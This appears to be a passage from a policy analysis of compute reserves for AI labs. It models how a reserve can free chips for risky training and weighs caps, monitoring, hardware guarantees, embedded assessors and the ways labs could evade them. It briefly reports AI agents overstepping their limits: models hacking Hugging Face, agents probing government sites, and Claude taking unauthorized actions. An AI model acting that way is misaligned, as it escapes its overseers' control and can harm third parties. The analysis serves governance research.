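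A matching pledge looks like an even trade. For each unit it draws, the lab places one unit of its own under monitoring and runs only approved work there. But the lab can pledge 20 of the 48 units that already serve customers. It then has 80 units that nobody monitors and needs only 36 of them for risky training, so the pledge changes nothing. If the lab pledges m units for each unit drawn, its risky training can be anything up to:

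K − mD

To limit risky training to 25 units, m would have to be 3.75, and the lab would have to place 75 of its 100 units under monitoring.

The pledge has the advantage of a simple penalty. If the lab runs an unapproved job on a pledged chip or takes the chip offline, it can lose the matching unit of the reserve. A supplier could also insist on monitoring the closely connected chips that suit large runs best, which would constrain the lab more than monitoring the same number of scattered chips.

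The table shows how the lab would divide its own 100 units under each condition if it kept its promise. The last row assumes that the safeguards are adequate for all the lab's training, so the table counts that training under other uses.

| Condition | Serving customers | Buffer | Risky training | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-only | 48 | 5 | 36 | 11 |
| One unit monitored for each unit drawn | 48 | 5 | 36 | 11 |
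| At least 60 units on customers | 60 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| At most 25 units on training | 48 | 5 | 25 | 22 |
| Safeguards for all training | 48 | 5 | 0 | 47 |

### Penalties that weaken the promise

The obvious penalty for breaking any of these promises is to cut off the recipient's supply. But a recipient wants a reserve because it fears a cutoff, so the more easily the supplier can withdraw, the less the recipient can rely on the reserve.

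This could remove a recipient's reason to forgo training. In the earlier race example, the country would stay out of the race only if it was at least 76% sure that the supplier would keep its promise. Suppose it is 90% sure, and the supplier then adds a safety condition that the country thinks carries a one-in-five chance of an unjustified cutoff. Its confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so it races, and the safety condition has led to more risky training.

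A penalty won't deter a lab if nobody expects the supplier to use it. For example, if the reserve keeps hospital software running, the supplier may be unwilling to cut off access, and a lab that knows this can ignore the condition.

Better checks let the supplier deter violations with a smaller penalty, which also makes the reserve safer for honest labs. Suppose breaking a cap is worth 10 to a lab and the supplier would catch it one time in four. If the lab cares only about its expected gain, it will comply only if the penalty is more than 40. If the supplier would catch it half the time, any penalty over 20 is enough. With a 5% chance of a false accusation, lowering the penalty from 40 to 20 cuts an honest lab's expected loss from 2 to 1.

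Fixed rules can also reduce the supplier's discretion. The contract could name the few events that trigger a penalty, such as an unannounced run or a quarter above the cap, and rule out penalties for a change of government or a trade dispute. The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan has published criteria of this sort, although a person still has to decide whether a request meets them.

Some rules could be built into the chips. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss chips with an additional processor that can prove what the chip has done and limit what it will do. They distinguish agreements to put a set of rules into these processors from enforcement at someone's discretion. They also include a baseline set of rules to fall back on when the parties cannot agree on an update. For a reserve, a similar fallback could keep essential services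 running during a dispute.

An independent administrator could decide whether a breach had occurred, since the supplier has an interest in the outcome. But the administrator would need real control over the compute. If the chips are in the supplier's country, that country's government can still order the data centre to cut off a foreign lab, whatever the administrator decides. It also matters who funds the administrator. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

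Graduated penalties would give the administrator options between doing nothing and cutting off the lab. The administrator might begin with a notice and 30 days to correct the problem, then charge market prices, then refuse new draws while existing services continued. Termination would come last, with enough warning for customers to move elsewhere. The lab could also leave a deposit with the administrator and lose part of it for each breach, which would punish the lab without interrupting anyone's service. But the deposit would have to be very large to matter to a company with more than $100 billion in cash.

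### The objection that conditions entrench dependence

A recipient that accepts a cap on its training, installs someone else's monitoring and gives up part of its buffer will find it harder to leave the arrangement. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use AI sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. They add that a state seeking influence may see this as a reason to share, which gives recipients good reason to be suspicious.

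One reply is that most of these recipients already depend on foreign chips and cloud companies, and their suppliers' governments can change the export rules at any time. A contract with fixed rules and notice periods might leave them less exposed than they are now. This argument is persuasive for a country with no prospect of its own supply, but much weaker for one that must give up a realistic chance of developing its own supply.

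Conditions are also easier for recipients to accept if they bind the supplier too. Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs by everyone, including American and Chinese companies, and they acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead. A cap that bound only recipients would keep them permanently behind the leader, and many governments already resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar division. Safety requirements cause less resentment because a recipient can train as much as it likes, provided it takes the same precautions as the leader.

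A hidden flaw in monitoring hardware could also let one country restrict another's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each device two security processors, one made by each of two rival blocs, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then exploit a back door alone, and other countries would be safe unless the two colluded. The duplication would raise costs, perhaps from 5% to 10% of a chip's price. It would not stop a supplier from openly breaking its promise.

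### Counting chips and classifying their work

Compute is easier to check than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to count. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of power, and that a few companies dominate the production of those chips.

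A recipient would first declare its chips and data centres, including those it rents. The administrator could check the declaration against chipmakers' sales records. An international registry of chips, which Sastry and colleagues discuss, would make this easier. Belfield wants each advanced chip to have a unique identity and thinks rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report large training runs and data centres to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

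A declaration shows how much compute a lab has, which is K in the model, but not how the lab divides it. Inspectors could visit data centres to count chips and look for tampering, and they would not have to examine every machine. If a lab is misusing 300 of its 30,000 declared chips and inspectors check 200 at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = about 87%

However, random checks work only on chips that the lab has declared, because inspectors cannot sample chips at a site they don't know about.

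Cloud companies can learn something about how their customers use chips without reading the customers' data. Training and inference make different demands on networks and power, and Scher and colleagues would start monitoring by separating the two. Belfield describes a check that reveals even less, only whether a chip is in use. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a run the lab has not announced.

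A classifier that recognised only updates to the model's weights as training could miss most of a reinforcement learning run, because most of the computation in such a run can be inference. In the earlier example, it would miss the 80% of the run that is inference. It would also miss the use of chips to generate synthetic data. A cap would therefore have to count inference for reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation as training, and checking it would require information about what the lab did with the model's answers.

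No single cloud company sees all of a large lab's work either. Anthropic rents from several, so an administrator would have to combine their reports. Google owns its data centres, so it would be reporting on itself.

Chips could close some of these gaps if they were built to keep a record that the lab could not alter. They could also enforce a rule directly. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting the connections between chips, so that a lab could not join too many of them in one large run, and requiring several parties to authorise a risky run. Limiting connections would do less to restrict reinforcement learning, which can use scattered chips.

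These guarantees are further from use than declarations or inspections. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie described their version as a proposed technology and expected existing commercial security features to be too weak for agreements between rival states. Production would also need oversight. In their example, testers take apart one in every thousand finished devices, which gives them a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them. New designs also wouldn't change the millions of chips already in data centres, which a reserve would have to cover by other means.

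### Assessors inside the labs

An assessor working inside a lab could see how it was using its chips and why. Labs began to test versions of this in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the exercise as a pilot to assess the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' intentions.

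Pressure for deeper access grew after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, to check whether it follows its stated training and safety practices. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to outside assessment.

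Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* details the agreements with four assessors that OpenAI announced in November. Anthropic went further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

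| Assessor and company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers one run |
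| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors examine how models behave and how well the companies' safeguards work. No company has asked them to certify how it divides its compute, which a cap or a duty to serve customers would require. METR's position at Anthropic comes closest. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish some commercially sensitive information, such as details of compute and training, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative.

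METR has already learned things from Anthropic's internal data that outsiders could not. It studied the data and interviewed employees for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said fully explaining the speedup could help others go faster.

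Redactions would be less of a problem for a reserve, because the supplier only needs to know whether a lab kept its promise, not how it trains its models. An assessor could see the full records and report a single fact, such as whether training stayed below the cap last quarter. But the supplier would then have to trust the assessor completely, since it could not check the assessor's reasoning.

OpenAI's arrangements would be a poor basis for such a report. An assessor that studies only the largest reinforcement learning run cannot tell whether freed chips were used for the second largest. Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

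Access to staff is another weakness. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Those limits would matter a great deal for a reserve, because a lab's own staff are the most likely to know about a cluster missing from the official list.

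Assessors also have little time. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand. Auditing compute should be easier than investigating what thousands of agents were trying to do, because the lab's scheduling software already records which team used which chips. But the assessor would still need to stay long enough to notice if the records changed.

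### Hidden chips and better algorithms

A cap on declared compute gives a lab a reason to leave some out. If a lab declares 100 units and keeps training to 25 of them, but trains on another 10 rented through an affiliate, it uses 35 units for training even though its declared figures are correct. The condition would have to cover affiliates, overseas rentals and any tenant that trains on the lab's behalf. Scher and colleagues propose searching for undeclared chips using supply records, power data, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. A cluster of 30,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with servers and cooling, uses about 42 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company, but a cluster of 300 uses less than half a megawatt and is easier to hide.

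Small clusters matter more as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with a given amount of compute become more capable every year, and that runs at their proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably produce better models by the time an agreement began. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds a year. In less than 18 months, a lab could stay within the limit and still match a model that takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, which is about what OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took.

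To hold capability steady, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds a year as well. After a little over four years it would reach 10²² FLOP, which 290 H100s can perform in a day, or 10 in a month. Chip declarations are unlikely to reveal a run that small. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. These measures are far more intrusive than a cap, and a commercial lab is unlikely to accept them in exchange for emergency compute.

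A reserve could instead revise its cap every year, but that would make the guarantee much weaker. The contract could set a schedule of reductions in advance, so the recipient would know what it was accepting, but a schedule written in 2025 would already be out of date if METR's estimate for Anthropic is typical of the industry. It might be better to tie the safety requirements to what a model can do in independent tests and use the cap only to decide which runs need testing. The tests would then have to happen during training, because otherwise a lab could finish a dangerous model before anyone outside had examined it.

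## Reserve designs compared

A supplier can limit redirection partly through the design of the reserve. In the model, risky training changes by p[(1 − a)D + b] − F. Each design choice changes the draw (D), its additionality (a), the cut in the developer's buffer (b), the share of freed compute that goes to risky training (p) or the training the developer forgoes (F). The figures for the 100-unit lab are illustrative.

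### What the supplier delivers

Money has the lowest additionality, and Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may value it more than help in kind. But money is a poor fallback in a shortage, because then it can only help one lab outbid another.

A lab keeps any chips the supplier hands over, so it can train on them after the emergency. Chips are also hard to stockpile because, as Belfield points out, new generations make them outdated within years or even months. A supplier would therefore have to use its reserve for other work and interrupt that work when a recipient needed the chips. Belfield also suggests that exporters could sell chips with limited connections to countries that are not allowed to buy ordinary ones, but a lab could use these to serve customers and train on its own chips.

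Cloud compute goes back to the supplier when the draw ends. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between renting direct access to hardware and renting a platform with the tools already set up. A supplier could offer a platform that only runs finished models, so the lab could serve its own model there but not train it. The lab would have to trust the supplier with its model's weights. Using the platform would still free the lab's other chips for training.

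Access to the supplier's model reduces D because many customers will not accept a substitute. For the same reason, the access is less useful to the lab. It also creates a risk of distillation.

### What triggers a draw

In the original example, the lab drew 20 units every day and cut its buffer by 10, which added 11 units of risky training. Suppose the reserve instead opens only when a cloud company fails, which happens 5% of the time, and the lab then draws 10 units. Its average draw falls to 0.5 units, but it still cuts its buffer by 10, as with the unused standby guarantee, and risky training rises by 5 units. The average draw is more than 97% smaller than in the original example, but the increase in risky training is only 55% smaller.

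If surges in demand can't trigger the reserve, the lab still has a reason to keep part of its own buffer. Suppliers should probably exclude surges anyway, because a developer decides how many chips to leave for its customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because heavy use of its Astra model had strained capacity. A demand trigger might have opened the reserve then, even if OpenAI could have moved chips from research instead.

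A last-resort trigger could remove most of the buffer effect. The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan supplies only countries that cannot get fuel in any other way. A compute reserve could similarly require a lab to move the chips in its training cluster to serving customers before it drew on the reserve. The reserve would then never protect the lab's training, so the lab would keep its own buffer for that. But a lab with a large training cluster would rarely qualify, and the supplier would need to see how the lab was using its own chips during an emergency.

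### Size and duration

A smaller reserve lowers both D and b, and so does sharing a reserve among labs. If a supplier promises the same 30 units to three labs that all depend on one cloud company, each can count on only 10, because all three may need the reserve at once. The labs then reduce their own buffers by less, but only because each can count on less of the reserve.

A fixed deductible, as in an insurance policy, gives up less of the reserve's value. Suppose the reserve covers only the part of a loss above 15 units. The lab still needs its own 15 units for smaller losses, so b is close to zero, yet it receives 15 units if it loses 30. The threshold has to be a fixed number because if the reserve opened whenever the lab's buffer ran out, the lab could keep a smaller buffer and draw sooner. But even with a deductible, the reserve can still protect training in a large emergency.

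Time limits work differently for compute than for oil. An importer can spread one month's supply of oil over a three-month disruption, but a lab cannot store compute. If it loses 10 units for three months and can draw on the reserve for only one, it needs another source of 10 units for the remaining two months. It has to keep its buffer unless it can rent those units before the first month ends, in which case the limit barely matters and b returns to 10. Short limits therefore reduce the buffer effect most when compute is scarce, which is also when labs most need longer cover.

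### The price of a draw and the price of the promise

A price that matched the market when the contract began can be far below it in a crisis. If rents rise by 60%, a lab that still pays the old price gets 37.5% off, which is a subsidy worth 7.5 units on a draw of 20. Charging the current price removes the subsidy, but a small company may then be unable to afford the reserve when it needs it.

Charging for draws does not reduce the buffer effect, because a lab that never draws pays nothing. The supplier would have to charge for the promise as well. If the lab pays 10 units' worth of rent for 10 idle units and the standby fee equals 6 units' worth, the lab saves only 4. For a lab that can rent as much compute as it wants, the increase in risky training then falls from 5 units to 2. But price is a weak control on frontier labs when chips are scarce, because a rich lab that cannot find enough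 chips will pay the fee and use all 10 units.

Selling compute cheaply for one purpose also gives the lab a reason to pass off other work as serving that purpose. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar problem with regional prices for AI services, which users could get around with virtual private networks.

### Who runs the hardware, and what it may do

A supplier that runs the machines can see what kind of work they do and stop it, but a recipient has less reason to fear a cutoff if it runs them itself, and may therefore forgo more training. Some hardware could divide control between the two. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party keeps renewing a digital certificate, but these would let the supplier shut down machines in the recipient's own building. A fixed rule built into the hardware would limit what the machines can do without giving the supplier that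 power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a rule that blocks the training of particularly risky types of model above a low compute limit.

Neither device affects a lab's other chips, including any stockpiled without such controls. Aarne and Petrie list such a stockpile as one way to get around the hardware.

Even a rule that allows labs only to serve customers needs careful wording. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, describes two ways around such a rule. A lab could have an outside company use its model to generate training data and send the data back, or it could train on records of customers' use. The group proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. A reserve would need both rules, although they would also stop a lab from using that data to improve its products.

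Covering a narrower use can raise a reserve's additionality. Safety research is an extreme case because labs seem to do little of it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that about 6% of research compute went to safety, based on best-effort labels for a single week. At that share, a lab with 25 units of research compute would use 1.5 for safety, so a reserve for safety research alone could free at most 1.5 units, however much the lab drew from it.

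If compute were reserved for safety research, the lab would have a strong reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work, and the two often overlap. The AI Futures Project suggests making labs publish the code and results, with limited exceptions, because a company gains little from research that its competitors can read. But this reserve would not keep customers' services running in an outage.

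### Four designs for the same lab

The four designs below combine these choices. In each, the supplier commits 30 units, and the lab puts half of its freed compute into risky training (p = 0.5) and forgoes none (F = 0).

- **Unrestricted cloud credits.** The lab draws 20 units every day and saves the rest for emergencies. As before, additionality is 0.4 and the buffer shrinks by 10.
- **A last-resort reserve at market price.** All 30 units stay on standby until the lab's supply fails and it cannot find another supplier. The lab keeps 5 units of its buffer for surges in demand.
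- **Named-service access.** The lab may use a model that the supplier runs, but only for hospital software, and it may not train on the answers. This work took 5 of the lab's own units, and hospitals now use another 3. The buffer shrinks by 1.
- **A matched reserve.** The lab draws as much as it would with credits, but places one of its own units under monitoring for each unit it draws. It chooses which.

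The last column shows what happens if the lab loses 30 of its own 100 units and protects its customers first, then its risky training, then everything else.

| Design | Everyday draw | Own compute freed by the draw | Cut in buffer | Risky training in normal times | Risky training after losing 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Unrestricted cloud credits | 20 | 12 | 10 | 36 | 32 |
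| Last-resort reserve | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Named-service access | 8 | 5 | 1 | 28 | 15 |
| Matched reserve | 20 | 12 | 10 | 36 | 32 |

Risky training increases least under named-service access, largely because the lab uses only 8 of the 30 units. This design protects the hospitals well but gives the lab's other customers nothing. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with a similar tradeoff on a larger scale, because it would preserve access to current AI.

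The matched reserve does no better than credits, because the lab pledges chips that were serving customers anyway. If the supplier chooses the chips instead, and monitors 20 of the lab's 30 closely connected units, large conventional runs can use only the other 10. But if producing attempts takes four-fifths of the compute in reinforcement learning, those 10 could handle the remaining fifth of a 50-unit run, which is larger than the 36-unit run the lab wants.

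Monitoring also uses compute. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. At that rate, monitoring 20 pledged units of compute would take another 4. Checking only the type of work should take less.

### When the chip supply is cut

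The last-resort reserve loses most of its advantage once its trigger is met. Risky training stays at 30 units after the loss, close to the 32 under unrestricted credits. Without a reserve, it would have fallen to 10. If the lab had to use its training chips for customers first, it would not qualify for a draw, because its remaining 70 units are enough for the 60 units of customer traffic.

A halt in the production of new chips would be a different emergency. According to Lawfare, most leading AI chips come from complex international supply chains, often with designs from companies such as Nvidia and manufacturing by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. A single failure could therefore affect every developer and the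 reserve's supplier at once.

The chips already in data centres would keep running, so labs would lose growth rather than existing capacity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which compute doubles every six months. In that scenario, a lab that expected to grow from 100 units to 200 would use up a 30-unit reserve in a little over two months. The contract would have to specify whether late deliveries count as a supply failure. If they did, the reserve would protect the lab's plans to expand its training.

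Credits might be of little use in such a shortage unless the supplier had kept machines free for them. Named-service access would probably be the most reliable, because the supplier could keep running the hospital software on existing chips.

### When a lab pauses training for safety

AI developers have paused some training several times in 2026. OpenAI halted training of its latest models on 25 September after its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). This was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and the company expects to need more. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took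 unauthorized actions* that Anthropic paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

A lab that pauses training has idle chips, so it has little need for a compute reserve. During its summer pause, OpenAI was short of secure environments instead, and it prioritized moving safety research into them.

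The last-resort reserve would rightly stay closed during a pause. Credits about to expire could do harm, because the lab might use them to generate data for training after the pause. The AI Futures Project identifies this loophole in pauses generally. The matched reserve would need a clause allowing a lab to leave monitored chips idle, or it would penalise the lab for stopping.

Everyday draws on the reserve could also make a pause more expensive. A lab that pauses training can earn money by using the idle chips to serve waiting customers. OpenAI had customers waiting in September, when Sam Altman was discussing a coordinated safety pause with staff. If a supplier's compute had already met that demand, the idle chips would have earned less.

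Named-service access could make it easier to pause deployment. If a lab discovers that a model its customers already use is dangerous, it could withdraw the model and keep hospitals running on the supplier's model.

If a reserve made a lab more willing to pause, the extra pauses would count as forgone training. To offset the increases in the table, the lab would have to stop all risky training for about 16 extra weeks a year with credits, 9 with the last-resort reserve and 6 with named-service access. Most pauses in 2026 were much shorter, and some stopped only part of a company's training.

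A lab can also make up for lost time. Gan shows that a lab whose compute doubles every six months could start a year late and still repeat its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In Gan's example, the lab spends the year on safety research and puts the spare compute into more of it. A real lab could use the spare compute to catch up, and a reserve would give it more compute for that.

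### When a lab breaks the terms

Unrestricted credits have few terms for a lab to break. With a last-resort reserve, a lab might falsely claim that its supply had failed, and the supplier could respond by refusing future draws. Losing access would hurt the lab, because it has given up 10 units of its buffer and may need months to replace them.

With named-service access, the supplier can block a lab that trains on the model's answers but cannot take back the answers the lab already has. If those answers made the lab's 28 units of risky training 10% more effective, the gain would equal 2.8 units, almost as much as the 3 units the design adds by freeing compute. The contract could protect the hospitals from a cutoff by letting them connect directly to the supplier if the lab breaks its promise.

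Under the matched reserve, a lab that trains on unmonitored chips does not break the terms. If it tampers with the monitored chips, the supplier can withdraw all 30 units, but the lab still has its own 100. It could keep serving all 68 units of customer traffic and use the other 32 for risky training, 7 more than before the reserve existed. That would leave it no buffer, so it might well cut back, but the supplier could not force it to.

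Belfield's proposal for states has a stronger penalty. Countries outside an inspection regime could not import large quantities of the newest chips until they complied. Chips become outdated quickly, so losing access to new ones would do more damage every year. But this penalty depends on governments controlling ordinary chip sales, which the supplier of a small reserve cannot do.

### The case for a simple reserve

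Strict terms may keep out the developers whose conduct matters most. Accepting a cap or an inspector is a small concession for a careful lab but a large one for a reckless lab, which can probably rent chips elsewhere. The supplier could end up monitoring only labs that pose little risk. Belfield acknowledges that restrictions on chips encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and efforts to build independent supply chains.

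Suppose strict terms would reduce a lab's risky training by 10 units, but the lab is only 20% likely to accept them. The expected reduction is 2 units. If lighter terms would reduce it by 4 units and the lab is 80% likely to accept them, the expected reduction is 3.2 units.

This argument works only if joining leads the lab to train less. If the light version is the last-resort reserve from the table, which adds 5 units, the same 80% chance means an expected increase of 4 units. The supplier would then do better if the lab refused. A simple reserve is therefore easiest to defend for a lab or country that trains mainly because it fears a cutoff, and hardest for one racing to stay ahead.

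Frontier labs may also accept more than this argument assumes. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower development, and both companies have let in outside assessors. But they may be less willing to accept limits that don't apply to their rivals. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

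Simple rules are also harder for a government to misuse. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on how companies divide their compute applies to all of them equally, while a government could use judgements about how risky each company is to punish one it dislikes.

A supplier could offer a small reserve with light terms to everyone and a larger one to labs that accept conditions on their own compute. With a standby guarantee of 5 units, a lab could cut its buffer by at most 5, which would add 2.5 units of risky training at p = 0.5. The larger reserve would give labs a reason to accept stricter terms, although a lab with plenty of chips and money might not want either reserve.
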